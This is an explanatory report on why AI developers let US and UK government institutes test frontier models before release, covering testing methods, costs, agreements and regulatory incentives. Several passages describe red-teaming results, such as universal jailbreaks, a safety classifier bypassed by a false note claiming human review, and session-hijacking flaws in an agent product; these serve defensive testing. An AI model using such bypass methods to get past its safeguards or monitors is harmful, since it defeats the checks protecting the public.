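# Why AI developers let governments test their models before release, and when they might stop

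## What voluntary testing access is and what it costs a developer

Pre-deployment access is an arrangement in which an AI developer lets an outside tester use a model before releasing it to customers or the public. Two government bodies, one American and one British, have had such access to leading developers' models since 2024. The American body is part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the measurement agency of the US Commerce Department. It started as the US AI Safety Institute, became the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) in June 2025, and since autumn 2026 has been the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI). The British body, the AI Security Institute (AISI), was called the AI Safety Institute until February 2025. Because the names have changed, this report calls them "the US center" and "the UK institute".

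Both test frontier models, the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. They look for dangerous abilities, such as skill at hacking or at biological work that could help make a weapon, and for flaws in the training, filters and monitoring that should stop a model from giving dangerous help. Neither can legally require a developer to hand over an unreleased model. Access is voluntary in that sense, even if developers face informal pressure to grant it, so a developer needs some reason to share its most valuable product weeks or days before launch.

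### How a test works

In autumn 2024 the two bodies jointly tested an upgraded version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a model from the American developer Anthropic. Their summary, NIST's *Pre-Deployment Evaluation of Anthropic’s Upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet*, covers four areas: biology, hacking, software and AI development, and the strength of the safeguards. The testers put questions to the model and usually had another model grade the answers. They also ran it as an agent, giving it software tools and a task and letting it work until it succeeded or ran out of steps. Scientists watched it work, and other specialists did red-teaming, which means deliberately attacking or misusing a system to find its flaws. For comparison, the testers had results from the previous Claude 3.5 Sonnet and from two models by OpenAI, Anthropic's main American rival.

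Most of the results were unremarkable. The model solved 13 of 40 public hacking challenges (32.5%), and the best comparison model solved 14 (35%). The UK institute used a different set of 47 challenges, most of them private, and the model solved 36% of the "apprentice" level tasks, against 29% for the best comparison model. In biology, the US testers found that the model performed well below human experts on most questions, though it sometimes beat them when given specialist software. The worst results were for the safeguards. Both teams could get past them with jailbreaks, which are inputs that get a model to answer requests it should refuse, and the UK team could do so routinely.

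Anthropic had these findings before it released the model on October 22. The public summary came out on November 19, and the UK institute left its biology findings out of it.

Governments have since gained deeper access. Anthropic's *Strengthening our safeguards through collaboration with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025) describes in unusual detail what a developer hands over. Government testers received several versions of a model, ranging from one with no safeguards to one with all of them. They could develop an attack on the unprotected version, then refine it against increasingly strong defenses. Testing an unprotected version also reveals capabilities that refusals would otherwise hide. Anthropic shared the design of its safeguards, a record of known weaknesses, its detailed rules on prohibited requests, and live scores from its classifiers, the filter programs that judge whether an exchange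 is harmful. Testers with this access have more to work with than those who can only prompt a model and read its answers, but less than those who can inspect its inner workings.

OpenAI has given similar access. In *How we’re working with frontier AI developers to improve model security*, the UK's AI Security Institute credited both companies with sharing non-public tools and details of their safeguards.

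The developer gets a list of vulnerabilities and sometimes advice on method. For instance, government testers found that harmful text could get past one of Anthropic's early classifiers if a false note claimed that a human had already reviewed the exchange, and Anthropic patched the flaw. Governments learn what the next generation of models can do before those models are released.

The time testers get varies considerably. The Substack post *Pre-Deployment Safety Testing Timelines for Frontier AI Models*, which miclchen compiled with the help of an AI model, collects the published figures, mostly from system cards (the reports developers issue with their models). The UK institute had eight days with Claude Opus 4.5 in November 2025 and three working days with Claude Opus 4.6 in February 2026. The US center had about a week with each model. For comparison, the European Union's code of practice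 for general-purpose AI treats 20 business days as a suitable minimum for most evaluations of serious risks. Many developers publish no durations, so these cases may not be typical.

### From the 2023 pledges to the 2026 agreements

The arrangement grew out of voluntary commitments that seven large AI companies, including OpenAI and Anthropic, made to the White House in 2023. According to SC Magazine's *OpenAI, Anthropic to give model access to NIST’s AI Safety Institute*, the companies agreed to put safety and security first, share information with government and researchers, and be open about what their models could and could not do. That November, at the first global AI Safety Summit, at Bletchley Park in England, governments accepted a role in testing the next generation of models.

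Britain was the first country to test models before release. In a 2024 report on its early work, its AI Security Institute wrote that it had already tested one frontier model before deployment. TechRepublic's *OpenAI and Anthropic Sign Deals With U.S. AI Safety Institute* cites a post by Jack Clark, Anthropic's head of policy, saying that the institute also tested the original Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which was released in June 2024. By then the US and British governments had agreed to develop tests together.

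The American agreements followed on August 29, 2024, when OpenAI and Anthropic each signed a memorandum of understanding. According to NIST's *U.S. AI Safety Institute Signs Agreements Regarding AI Safety Research*, the memoranda gave the US center access to major new models before and after public release. The center planned to suggest safety improvements to the companies, working closely with its British counterpart. The announcement included no minimum period of access, no definition of a "major" model and no penalty for a company that stopped giving access.

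Voluntary testing continued after the change of president. On June 3, 2025, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick renamed the center and complained that national security had long been a pretext for "censorship and regulations." But the Commerce Department's *Statement from U.S. Secretary of Commerce Howard Lutnick* (2025) kept voluntary agreements and model evaluations among the center's tasks, with a focus on "demonstrable risks" such as cyberattacks and biological or chemical weapons. It also added new tasks, including assessing foreign AI systems and resisting burdensome regulation abroad. NIST's *CAISI Works with OpenAI and Anthropic to Promote Secure AI Innovation* (2025) reports that in September 2025 the center was still working with the UK institute on OpenAI's and Anthropic's systems.

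On May 5, 2026, the center announced agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI. According to NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*, it had completed more than 40 evaluations, some on leading models that were still unreleased. That figure includes more than pre-release tests, since the agreements also cover assessments after launch. The new terms allow testing in classified settings and let evaluators from other parts of the government take part. NIST also said that developers often supply models with reduced or removed safeguards. A spokesperson told Axios for *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* that OpenAI and Anthropic were still participating under updated memoranda.

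The latest change came on September 29, 2026, when President Trump ordered the executive branch to replace "artificial intelligence" with "super intelligence", as the Commerce Department's *Super Intelligence* page explains. Apart from that term, the center's task list is nearly word for word what it was in 2025.

### The June 2026 order and the August framework

Until mid-2026, access rested on agreements between individual companies and the center. Executive Order 14409, which Trump signed on June 2, 2026, added a second route through the national security agencies. The order, published in the Federal Register as *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), gave officials 60 days to set up a classified process for measuring models' hacking abilities and setting the threshold at which a model counts as a "covered frontier model". The director of the National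 Security Agency (NSA), the US signals intelligence service, decides which models cross that threshold. Officials also had 60 days to set up a voluntary framework through which developers could ask whether a model qualifies, give the government access to it, and help choose the "trusted partners" who would get it early.

Under the order, the access period is up to 30 days before the developer plans to release the model to *other trusted partners*, though news reports often describe it as up to 30 days before release. Those partners may have the model for some time before the public does, so a developer could be handing it over well over a month before launch. However, 30 days is the maximum. Tech Times' *Trump AI Order Creates Voluntary 30-Day Review Window for Frontier Models* (2026) rightly stressed that the order imposes no waiting period and gives officials no veto.

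Section 3(c) explicitly bars officials from reading it as authority for mandatory licensing, preclearance or permits for new AI models. But section 5(a) preserves every power that agencies already hold under other laws, and those powers can be considerable. In mid-June, the Commerce Department sent Anthropic an export-control directive that made the company take two models offline, according to *白宫召集AI巨头闭门会，美版AI模型监管框架确定了？* (高, 2026), an article for the Chinese business outlet Yicai.

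The White House announced on August 3 that it had completed the framework on time, and it briefed AI companies on the contents the next day but did not publish them. CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* reported that the document was still secret on September 10, so outsiders know about it only through people who attended the briefings or heard about them.

Their accounts, in Axios' *Scoop* (2026), describe a framework that covers only closed models, whose developers keep the underlying files private, and only those that have state-of-the-art capabilities and pose national security risks. Nobody at the briefings got a clear definition of either phrase. The order itself does not exclude open models, which anyone can download, and Mitchell (2026), in *SCOOP*, reported that officials were considering whether to include them in the framework. Officials also asked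 for versions as close to launch as possible. A mix of administration officials would carry out the reviews, with no single agency in charge.

Under one reported term that could matter a great deal to developers, models would sit in high-security environments with detailed access logs during the review, and "employees would be limited" in using them. Nolan (2026), in *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren’t happy*, read this as a limit on the developer's own staff. That seems the most likely meaning, though the phrase could also refer to government reviewers.

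### What a developer pays and what it may get

The first demand on a developer is staff time. During critical phases, Anthropic kept daily communication channels open with the government testers and held frequent technical sessions with them. Staff also had to prepare different versions of each model and the accompanying documents. That work presumably fell to the people who build the safeguards, shortly before launch, when they had the least time to spare.

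Companies have fought most openly over delay. A developer can run government tests in parallel with its own, so the review need not delay release by its full length, but the industry still cared how long it could last. A rejected draft of the June order allowed up to 90 days, and some industry officials wanted 14, according to BGR's *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026), an analysis by a Washington lobbying firm. If Nolan's reading of the employee limits is right, a month's delay would affect more than sales, because developers use their unreleased models in their own work.

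Testing also puts a developer's secrets at risk. A government tester may hold a model without protections, a plan of the defenses and a list of their known weaknesses, which is nearly everything a thief would want. Adding reviewers creates more places where a leak could start. The June order requires terms on confidentiality, cybersecurity, insider risk and intellectual property, but under section 5(c) it creates no right that anyone can enforce in court. A developer whose secrets leaked would have to rely on a separate contract or some other law.

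Finally, a developer risks a hostile finding, a test result that could harm it commercially, legally or politically. The 2024 test of Claude 3.5 Sonnet produced a mild one. Both governments said publicly that they could get around the model's safeguards, but only four weeks after launch, and they added that other systems had the same weakness. A grave result shortly before a launch would be more damaging. The June order adds a similar risk, since a developer that asks about a model may learn that the NSA considers it dangerous, by a standard the developer may never see in full.

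Developers may gain four things in return. The most tangible is better safeguards, because government testers know things about intelligence work and real attackers, some of them secret, that private firms mostly do not.

A developer may also hope for fewer or milder binding rules, meaning laws that would compel testing or let officials delay or block a release. The case for compelling access is less urgent where governments already have it. There is a hint of this in Britain, where the minister Kanishka Narayan told Parliament in July 2026 that legislation might eventually come, according to eWeek's *UK Weighs Statutory AI Pre-Deployment Testing Amid Agent Security Incidents*. In the same evidence, he noted that the UK institute already had early access to recent models from Google DeepMind, Anthropic and OpenAI.

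Testing may also earn the trust of customers. Tech Times suggested that the banks, hospitals, defense contractors and federal agencies that buy from AI companies might prefer a supplier whose models the government has examined. Cooperation may also protect a developer from retaliation. A person familiar with the talks on the August framework said in Axios' *What Trump's AI framework means for China* (2026) that the framework depends on companies wanting to be in the government's "good graces", and such companies presumably also fear losing its favor.

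A developer that is free to choose will cooperate as long as it expects to gain more than it loses. A hostile finding or retaliation may never come, so the developer has to weigh each by how likely it seems. The balance can also differ between governments. An American company that sells to federal agencies and is subject to US export law depends more on the US government's goodwill than on the UK government's, even if the two testing teams are equally good.

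The rule's obvious weakness is that, with enough imagination, one can find gains and drawbacks to explain any decision after the fact. It becomes informative when only one of them changes, for example when a rival's launch makes a week's delay more damaging while the tests are as useful as before. The "free choice" condition also limits the rule. If officials can badly hurt a company that refuses, the company may still be weighing gains against drawbacks, but its cooperation is poor evidence that it values the testing.

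### Restriction and withdrawal

A developer that finds access too burdensome can restrict it without ending it. It can give the tester a model later, for fewer days or with shallower access, hold back some models, or give access to one government but not another. Withdrawal means ending a government's pre-deployment access altogether, whether or not the developer announces it.

In September 2026, Anthropic reportedly withheld Claude Mythos 5.1 from the UK institute before release. This was a sharp change, because in April the institute had been the only government body outside the United States with access to an earlier Mythos model, according to The Star's *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026). But the decision restricted access to a single model, which does not by itself show that the relationship is over. A Cabinet Office spokesperson quoted in ITPro's *Anthropic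 reportedly withholds access to Mythos 5.1 from UK safety testing body* insisted that the institute still worked closely with Anthropic, though British officials have reason to play down a rift.

Suppose OpenAI withdrew from testing without announcing it, by letting its memorandum with the US center lapse and sending it no more unreleased models. Outsiders would struggle to notice, because at launch they couldn't tell whether OpenAI had skipped testing once or stopped altogether. It might take two or three more releases to find out.

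## The view that developers cooperate because the testing helps them

The simplest explanation for voluntary access is that developers get useful work out of the testing. Government testers find flaws that company staff missed, they don't charge for the work, and some of them can use secret information that private testers may not see.

The people involved mostly describe the arrangement this way. Anthropic wrote in September 2025 that the US center and the UK institute had "materially improved the security of our systems". OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025) says that outside experts help the company spot problems it might otherwise miss, and that governments bring national security expertise. When Microsoft signed up in May 2026, it expected to develop shared datasets and testing workflows with government scientists, according to Insurance Journal's *Microsoft, Google and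 xAI to Give Government Early Access to AI Models* (2026).

Companies have reasons to be polite about a government partner, so compliments count for little. The flaws and the fixes are better evidence.

### The flaws that testers found in 2025

On September 12, 2025, OpenAI and Anthropic each published an account of about a year of work with the two government bodies, and OpenAI's is more specific.

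The US center tested ChatGPT Agent, a product that operates a computer on the user's behalf, and found two previously unknown security flaws. Under certain conditions, a skilled attacker could have used them to control the computer session and pose as the user on other websites. The testers at first thought OpenAI's protections made the flaws useless to an attacker, but they then built an attack that worked about half the time. OpenAI fixed the problem within one business day of the center reporting it, and credited the discovery to a team that knew both conventional computer security and AI.

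In May 2025, the UK institute began testing the safeguards against biological misuse in ChatGPT Agent and GPT-5. OpenAI gave it prototypes of the safeguards, models with some guardrails removed, and the company's internal rules on biological misuse. OpenAI also let the testers read the reasoning of the AI monitor that checks conversations for danger, and switched off the system that would have banned their accounts. The two teams met about once a week through the launches in July and August.

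That work produced more than a dozen detailed vulnerability reports. Some led to engineering changes, some to changes in how OpenAI enforced its policies, and some to extra training for its classifiers. OpenAI did not say how long these changes took. The institute judged the safeguards substantially stronger by the end. Building an attack that beat the whole system required sophisticated techniques and set off many warnings, so monitoring would probably have caught a real attacker.

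Anthropic didn't publish the number of flaws or how long they took to fix. Apart from the false notes about human review, the flaws it listed mostly let disguised requests get past its classifiers. The government teams also built automated systems to improve their attacks. One of their jailbreaks exposed a whole class of weaknesses, and Anthropic restructured its safeguards instead of fixing only that one flaw. This may be the best evidence in either account for the view, because companies don't normally rebuild their safeguards just to please a government.

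All of this evidence comes from organizations that benefit if the partnership looks good. NIST cited the two companies' posts as proof of what the US center had achieved. The US team also did its red-teaming of ChatGPT Agent after release, although early access had helped it understand the system. A tester without early access might have found the same two flaws somewhat later. OpenAI wrote that ongoing work can yield more than one-off tests before a launch do.

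So the usefulness of the testing explains why a developer would work with governments, but only partly why it would give them access before release. The case for early access is stronger for safeguards, because customers and attackers never encounter a flaw that the developer fixes before launch. Both government teams tested versions of Anthropic's classifiers before the company deployed Claude Opus 4 and 4.1.

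### What the 2026 system cards add

OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026), published in July, describes several rounds of safeguard testing by the UK institute, with OpenAI making repairs between rounds. In every round, the institute found universal jailbreaks for hacking tasks, often within hours. A universal jailbreak works on many different prohibited requests without being redesigned. The jailbroken model could carry out long tasks such as finding vulnerabilities and writing code to exploit them, apparently with no loss of skill. OpenAI worked to block each reported jailbreak before launch, but the institute expected further testing to find similar ones.

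OpenAI clearly benefited from this testing. It learned that a competent team could defeat its defenses in an afternoon, and the people who showed this would not use the result to attack anyone.

An episode three months earlier fits this view less well. According to *GPT-5.5 and the broken state of government evals* (2026), an article in the AI policy newsletter Transformer, the UK institute found a universal jailbreak for GPT-5.5 after six hours of expert work. OpenAI changed the safeguards, but the institute could not verify the final version before release. The company relied on its own outside red-teaming campaigns to confirm that the final changes worked. A developer that valued the institute's testing above all would presumably have wanted the team that broke the old defenses to try the new ones. OpenAI either thought its other testers were good enough or was unwilling to wait.

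Government results can also be one of several measurements a developer uses. In its July 2026 system card for Claude Opus 5, Anthropic reported five hacking evaluations alongside the UK institute's tests on a cyber range, a simulated network where a model can attempt attacks. Anthropic concluded that Opus 5 was better at hacking than Opus 4.8 and worse than Mythos 5. The institute's result presumably made that ranking more credible, but Anthropic had plenty of other evidence for it.

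### How secret knowledge can improve a test

An AI company's staff can't reliably tell which of its model's answers could help someone build a nuclear weapon, because the facts they would need are classified. Anthropic therefore turned to the National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA), the part of the US Energy Department responsible for the country's nuclear weapons. Axios' *Anthropic, feds test whether AI will share sensitive nuke info* (2024) reported that NNSA staff began red-teaming Claude 3 Sonnet in April 2024, and that Anthropic kept the findings to itself because of their sensitivity.

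In August 2025 the partners announced a classifier that picks out worrying conversations about nuclear weapons. Anthropic explained how they built it without either side giving up its secrets:

1. NNSA staff spent a year attacking Claude in a secure environment. They could judge its answers against what they knew, and that knowledge never had to leave the building.
2. They drew up a list of signs that separate worrying conversations about weapons from harmless ones about energy, medicine or policy. They wrote it at a classification level that let them share it with Anthropic.
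3. Anthropic used the list to build the classifier. It also took example prompts from NNSA and generated many more to use as a test. FedScoop's *Anthropic developing a new tool to detect concerning AI talk* put the number at more than 300. Because the prompts were artificial, Anthropic did not have to show the government its users' conversations.
4. NNSA checked whether the classifier's verdicts matched the correct labels. Anthropic made adjustments, and the two repeated the cycle.

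The company receives a judgment that a certain kind of conversation is worrying, but not the classified fact that makes it worrying. Enough of these judgments would reveal something about the secret, which is presumably why NNSA took such care over the list, though they would reveal far less than the underlying documents.

In testing, the classifier caught 94.8% of the weapons queries and raised no false alarms, for an overall accuracy of 96.2%. Axios' *Anthropic, DOE team up to spot dangerous nuclear chats* (2025) reported that it labeled the other 5.2% of harmful conversations as benign. The lack of false alarms is weaker evidence than it sounds, because the test included few harmless prompts. The percentages imply that nearly three-quarters of the prompts were harmful, which leaves about 80 harmless ones in a set of 300. A classifier that wrongly flagged one harmless conversation in 100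 would still have a better than 40% chance of flagging none of those 80.

The classifier did raise false alarms once Anthropic ran it on part of its real traffic. During a period of news about the Middle East, it flagged people who were only discussing current events. A second tool, which summarizes several flagged conversations together, correctly identified these conversations as harmless. The classifier also caught Anthropic's own red-teamers, who didn't know it was running.

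The US center tries to bring the same sort of knowledge to other dangers through the TRAINS Taskforce (Testing Risks of AI for National Security), which it chairs. According to NIST's *U.S. AI Safety Institute Establishes New U.S. Government Taskforce*, the founding members in November 2024 included the Defense Department and the NSA, the Energy Department and ten of its laboratories, the Homeland Security Department, and the National Institutes of Health. By May 2026, more than ten agencies were taking part. They contribute experts and equipment, develop tests together and run joint red-teaming exercises on subjects from chemical weapons to critical infrastructure.

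Suppose an intelligence analyst knows that a hostile group is stuck on one step in making a toxin. The analyst could add a few questions about that step to a much longer biology test. The developer would learn that its model was too helpful in one area of chemistry and could tighten the safeguards there, but it wouldn't learn that the group existed or where it was stuck.

Sometimes a test question would itself reveal sensitive information. This is one reason the May 2026 agreements allow testing in classified settings, where officials can ask a model things they could never type into a company's website. The more secret the test, the less the developer can learn from it, because it may get back only a vague summary that is difficult to act on. Some of the benefit also goes to national security agencies, since one of the taskforce's aims, listed in a March 2026 presentation by NIST (2026),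 is to pass findings to them for their own use.

Secret tests are also hard to check. A proposal published by the Federation of American Scientists, a Washington policy group, criticized the classified benchmarking in the June 2026 executive order because nobody with the relevant expertise could catch errors. It suggested giving that job to research centers the government already funds. Developers might share the worry, since they could not tell whether a poor result reflected a real danger or a badly written test.

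The nuclear classifier is the clearest public example of secret knowledge improving a safeguard. Finding the flaws that OpenAI and Anthropic described in September 2025 took skill, time and deep access, but none of them obviously required secret knowledge. It may have helped in other cases that nobody can publish, but outsiders can't give those much weight.

The nuclear work is also limited evidence about pre-deployment access, because NNSA's pilot covered Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which was already public, and the finished classifier monitors live conversations. Anthropic also dealt with NNSA directly, so a developer could stop giving the US center unreleased models and still get the government's help with nuclear questions.

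### What private testers offer

Price is the least important difference between government and private testing. *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025) says OpenAI offers to pay all of its outside assessors, in money or in free use of its models. Some decline the money, so private testing can be free too. The sums are also small for these companies. OpenAI used more than 700,000 GPU-hours (hours of work by a specialized AI chip) on an automated search for universal jailbreaks in GPT-5.6. Even at an assumed dollar per hour, that is more than $700,000 for one kind of test on one family of models. A company with that budget won't give a government its most valuable unreleased product just to save on private testers' fees.

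Private testers can get deep access too. OpenAI has given them models with fewer safeguards and let several of them read the models' reasoning. Four private firms spent more than a month looking for jailbreaks in GPT-5.6, and they could see nearly as much of how its safeguards worked as the UK institute could. Before launch, OpenAI fixed everything the firms found.

This is the closest available evidence to a direct comparison, and it slightly favors the government. The UK institute kept finding universal jailbreaks even though OpenAI also had four other teams and a large automated search looking for them. But OpenAI did not say how many jailbreaks the private firms found, or whether they were the same ones. Any skilled team might have succeeded at that stage.

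The next major release is harder to interpret. OpenAI classed GPT-6 Astra as its first model to reach the "critical" level of hacking ability. In Astra's September 2026 system card, OpenAI reported that four private firms had looked for jailbreaks and found none that met the company's criteria for a serious one. In tests by the private security lab Irregular, Astra solved 86 of 226 hacking challenges on real software and hardware, compared with 34 for the best GPT-5.6 model. SecureBio, a biosecurity organization, found that Astra's safeguards refused 82.9% of the requests they should have refused, up from 66.2%.

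OpenAI's section on jailbreak testing for Astra mentions no government test of the safeguards, whereas the GPT-5.6 card had a separate section on the UK institute's work. The institute may still have tested Astra's safeguards, and OpenAI may have reported that test elsewhere or left it out. If it did not, the private firms' clean result could mean either that the defenses had improved or that the best attackers were absent. OpenAI's own tests at least partly support the first explanation. Astra withstood 91.5% of a fixed set of hacking jailbreaks, compared with 59% for the best GPT-5.6 model.

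Developers often group government and private testers together. Anthropic lists METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, with the US center and the UK institute as its outside evaluators. OpenAI's April 2026 card for GPT-5.5 puts Irregular's hacking evaluation next to those of the two governments. The US center also gets private benchmarks and data through agreements with partners, which the March 2026 presentation says include METR, SecureBio, the research organization RAND and the data company Scale AI. When the center runs a test that someone else wrote, a developer could get much the same result from whoever wrote it.

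Private testers have an advantage over government ones because developers can control them more easily. OpenAI reviews and approves what private testers publish, and its contracts treat the output of unreleased models as confidential. The US center's memoranda also provide for confidential sharing of results, but a developer can stop working with a contractor much more easily than with a government. Governments also can't claim to run safer tests, since OpenAI disclosed that its models had reached the public internet during evaluations by both the UK institute and Irregular.

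That leaves few things that only a government can offer. The most important is classified threat knowledge and the authority to decide who may see it. Even here, private evaluators may be catching up. *Gatekeeping the Frontier*, an analysis from the British defense think tank RUSI, reports that some have begun developing their methods alongside national security institutes. A firm whose staff hold security clearances could in principle do much of what the taskforce does, but it would need the government's permission, which officials could withdraw.

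Governments can also get rival companies to agree on what to measure. Brookings' *A technical AI government agency plays a vital role* (2025) argued that only a government agency has the authority to bring everyone together. This is probably true, and agreement benefits the industry as a whole. But it is a weaker reason for any one developer to hand over a model, because companies that stay out can also use the resulting standards.

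### What $10 million a year can buy

The US center gets $10 million a year, about one-eighth of the UK institute's budget, according to ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026). That would put the UK budget at around $80 million. At the assumed price, OpenAI's automated search on GPT-5.6 would have used 7% of the US center's annual budget. The center carried out 40-odd evaluations in the first 20 months of its agreements. If it had spent its whole budget on them, at the current rate, with nothing left for standards, research or studies of Chinese models, it would have had about $400,000 for each.

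The center has more resources than this suggests. Developers supply the models, private groups supply some of the tests, and the agencies in the taskforce supply experts and laboratories that would be very expensive to duplicate. A few good people can also find a serious flaw without spending much, as in the ChatGPT Agent case. The center can therefore be useful without matching a developer's spending, as long as it employs or borrows people who think of something the developer did not.

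This makes it very dependent on its staff, and it has had trouble keeping them. The first director, Elizabeth Kelly, now works at Anthropic. In April 2026 the government chose Collin Burns, who had done research at OpenAI and Anthropic, as director, but reversed the decision within days. His replacement, Chris Fall, resigned after a few months. The head of NIST has been acting director since, and ABC News reported other departures. In the March 2026 presentation, officials were already asking NIST's advisers how to recruit talented AI researchers faster.

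The center has also stopped publishing its findings. That is bad for the public, but it does not necessarily make the center less useful to developers, who receive results privately.

The UK institute looks much healthier. It has evaluated frontier models since November 2023, and UK AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* credits dozens of contributors. Its published record is also stronger. It sent OpenAI more than a dozen vulnerability reports in 2025 and found universal jailbreaks in every round of testing on GPT-5.6. Money is one possible reason for the difference, but the US center may also have found things it can't discuss. Still, the public evidence alone favors the UK institute for attacking a model's safeguards.

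OpenAI has asked policymakers to give the American center more money and support. In a policy proposal, it argued that frontier testing takes expertise, resources and access that no US state can fully replicate. A company that found the tests useless would probably not lobby for more of them. But the same proposal calls for a single national system of safety rules, and a stronger federal tester would help OpenAI argue for one whether or not the tests found any flaws.

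### Where cooperation should last and where it should fade

If developers cooperate mainly because the testing helps them, cooperation should last longest where secret knowledge matters most. It should last longest on nuclear weapons, where private testers are furthest behind and a company can't safely judge the answers on its own. Biological and chemical weapons and hacking by foreign states should come next, because some of the useful knowledge is secret but much of it is not. Cooperation should end first on tests of general ability in coding, reasoning and mathematics, which the US center also runs, because developers and private groups can measure the same things without government help.

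Jailbreak testing lies in between. The UK institute has been very good at it, but the work depends more on skill than on secrets, and skilled people can change employers. If private firms began to find everything the institute finds, developers would have less reason to give it early access. The auditors promised under the White House accord could become another substitute. The GPT-6 Astra card is what we would expect to see early in such a change, though one card does not establish a trend.

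Staff losses should have the same effect more quickly. A developer would notice when the people on the weekly call stopped telling it anything new. It might then keep the agreement but send models later or for fewer days. If the best testers had moved to a private firm, it could hire that firm instead. Some cooperation could survive without pre-deployment access, because much of the benefit in 2025 came from continuing work on products already public.

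Outside the fields where American secrets matter, a developer that cared only about finding flaws would cut back on the small, depleted US center before the UK institute. But Anthropic reportedly restricted the UK institute in its decision on Claude Mythos 5.1, even though the institute had the better public record. The usefulness of the testing is therefore unlikely to fully explain how developers treat the two.

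## The view that developers cooperate to head off binding rules and win trust

Developers could have good reasons to allow government testing even if they learned nothing from it. Lawmakers may feel less need to pass a law if officials can already examine the models, and customers may feel safer buying them. Both effects depend more on people knowing that the tests happen than on what the testers find.

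### How a threat of regulation can produce cooperation

Economists worked out the argument about lawmakers by studying pollution. In *Voluntary Environmental Agreements* (1998), Kathleen Segerson and Thomas Miceli modeled a regulator who asks a company to clean up voluntarily while a stricter law remains possible. The company will accept any deal that costs it less than the law's cost multiplied by the chance it passes, so a weak threat leads to only a modest clean-up. The result also depends on which side bargains better, and a voluntary deal can therefore protect the public much less than the law would have.

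In *Self-Regulation and Social Welfare* (2000), John Maxwell, Thomas Lyon and Steven Hackett looked at citizens who want a law but must spend time and money organizing and lobbying for it. If an industry cleans up enough on its own, the law would no longer bring them enough further benefit to justify the effort. Everyone can be better off because they avoid a political fight, but the industry only has to do enough to keep its critics from organizing. The economists also found that American companies cut toxic releases more where membership in conservation groups, their measure of the threat of regulation, had grown.

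The same reasoning applies to AI testing. If cooperation lowers the chance of binding rules from *p* to *q*, and the rules would cost a developer *C*, cooperation is worth (*p* − *q*) × *C* to the developer.

In a hypothetical case, binding rules would cost each of five developers $2 billion. The chance of such rules is 40% if none of the developers cooperates and 25% if all of them do, so full cooperation saves each one an expected $300 million (0.15 × $2 billion). Testing costs each participant $80 million, which leaves each one $220 million better off than if none had cooperated.

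But one developer's decision moves the chance by only 3 points. That is worth $60 million to the developer, which is $20 million less than it pays for testing. It also benefits from the others' cooperation whether or not it joins them:

| | The other four cooperate | The other four refuse |
|---|---|---|
| This developer cooperates | gains $220 million | loses $20 million |
| This developer refuses | gains $240 million | gains nothing |

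A developer is $20 million better off refusing to cooperate, whatever the others do. Economists call this free-riding. If all five do it, each gives up $220 million.

The result depends heavily on assuming that each developer counts equally. If lawmakers instead treated a single refusal as proof that self-regulation had failed, the last holdout would destroy the whole $300 million benefit, and joining would easily be worth its $80 million cost. Frontier AI may be closer to this second case, because it has only a handful of leading companies and they are all well known in Washington. A developer would also gain by cooperating alone if it expected rules to cost it more than about $2.7 billion, or if the testers gave it security fixes worth $25 million. Avoiding rules can therefore be decisive without being the main motive.

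Cooperation could also make binding rules more likely. Officials might find something alarming in the tests, or learn from them how to write a workable law. If the chance of rules rose from 40% to 45%, each developer's expected costs would rise by $100 million, on top of the cost of testing.

### What voluntary programs achieved in the chemical industry

The American chemical industry launched its Responsible Care program in the late 1980s, after a gas leak at a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people. Members promised to follow a code of safe and clean practice, but for years the program had no outside inspections and no real penalties. In *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions* (2000), Andrew King and Michael Lenox compared members with other chemical companies. Dirtier companies were more likely to join, and members then improved more slowly than nonmembers.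 They concluded that without sanctions, such a program attracts companies that want a good reputation without doing the work to earn it.

The evidence on the 33/50 program is more mixed. In 1991 the US Environmental Protection Agency asked companies to cut their releases of 17 toxic chemicals from 1988 levels by 33% by 1992 and 50% by 1995. The country met the final target a year early. Madhu Khanna and Lisa Damon (1999) concluded that the program reduced participants' releases. But Shanti Gamper-Rabindran (2006) excluded two chemicals that companies had to phase out anyway under the Clean Air Act, and found no reduction in the chemical industry, though participants in some other industries cut their emissions.

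Robert Innes and Abdoul Sam (2008) found that participants got fewer government inspections afterwards, and the prospect of this seems to have been one reason companies joined. A company can't get lighter inspection by letting others do the work, so this reward removes much of the temptation to free-ride.

AI testing should be harder to fake than membership in Responsible Care, because government staff use the model themselves and can see how well the safeguards work. But they can't always check the final version, as the GPT-5.5 episode showed.

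### The 2023 pledges and California's SB 1047

Companies made their 2023 pledges to the White House under an open threat of regulation. The White House wrote in *Biden-Harris Administration Secures Voluntary Commitments from Eight Additional Artificial Intelligence Companies* (2023) that it was moving "urgently on regulatory action" while working with companies on immediate steps. Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, note that the companies intended to keep their promises until regulations on the same issues came into force, so on paper the pledges were not a substitute for regulation.

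The threat of binding rules was more specific in August 2024, when OpenAI and Anthropic signed their agreements with the US center. California's legislature was then finishing work on SB 1047, a bill covering models that cost more than $100 million to train. It would have required developers to write safety plans, keep the ability to shut a model down, hire outside auditors and hold back any model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm. The state's attorney general could have sued developers that broke these rules.

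OpenAI opposed the bill, arguing that rules for frontier models should come from the federal government. On the day the agreements became public, its chief executive, Sam Altman, wrote on X that it was important for this kind of testing to happen at the national level. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill a month later and mentioned the US center's work on national security risks in his explanation. The existence of a federal body was therefore at least convenient for the bill's opponents.

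The timing is only weak evidence for this view. Companies and federal agencies rarely negotiate an agreement in a few weeks, and the companies had promised outside testing in 2023, before SB 1047 was introduced. Anthropic had already let the UK institute test a model in June 2024. After winning amendments to the bill, it also told Newsom that the benefits probably outweighed the costs, which a company trying to head off the law would be unlikely to say.

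The period after the veto is a better test. A developer that had cooperated only to stop SB 1047 could have reduced its cooperation in October 2024, and again in January 2025, when an administration openly hostile to AI regulation took office. Instead, OpenAI and Anthropic gave both governments deeper access over the following year.

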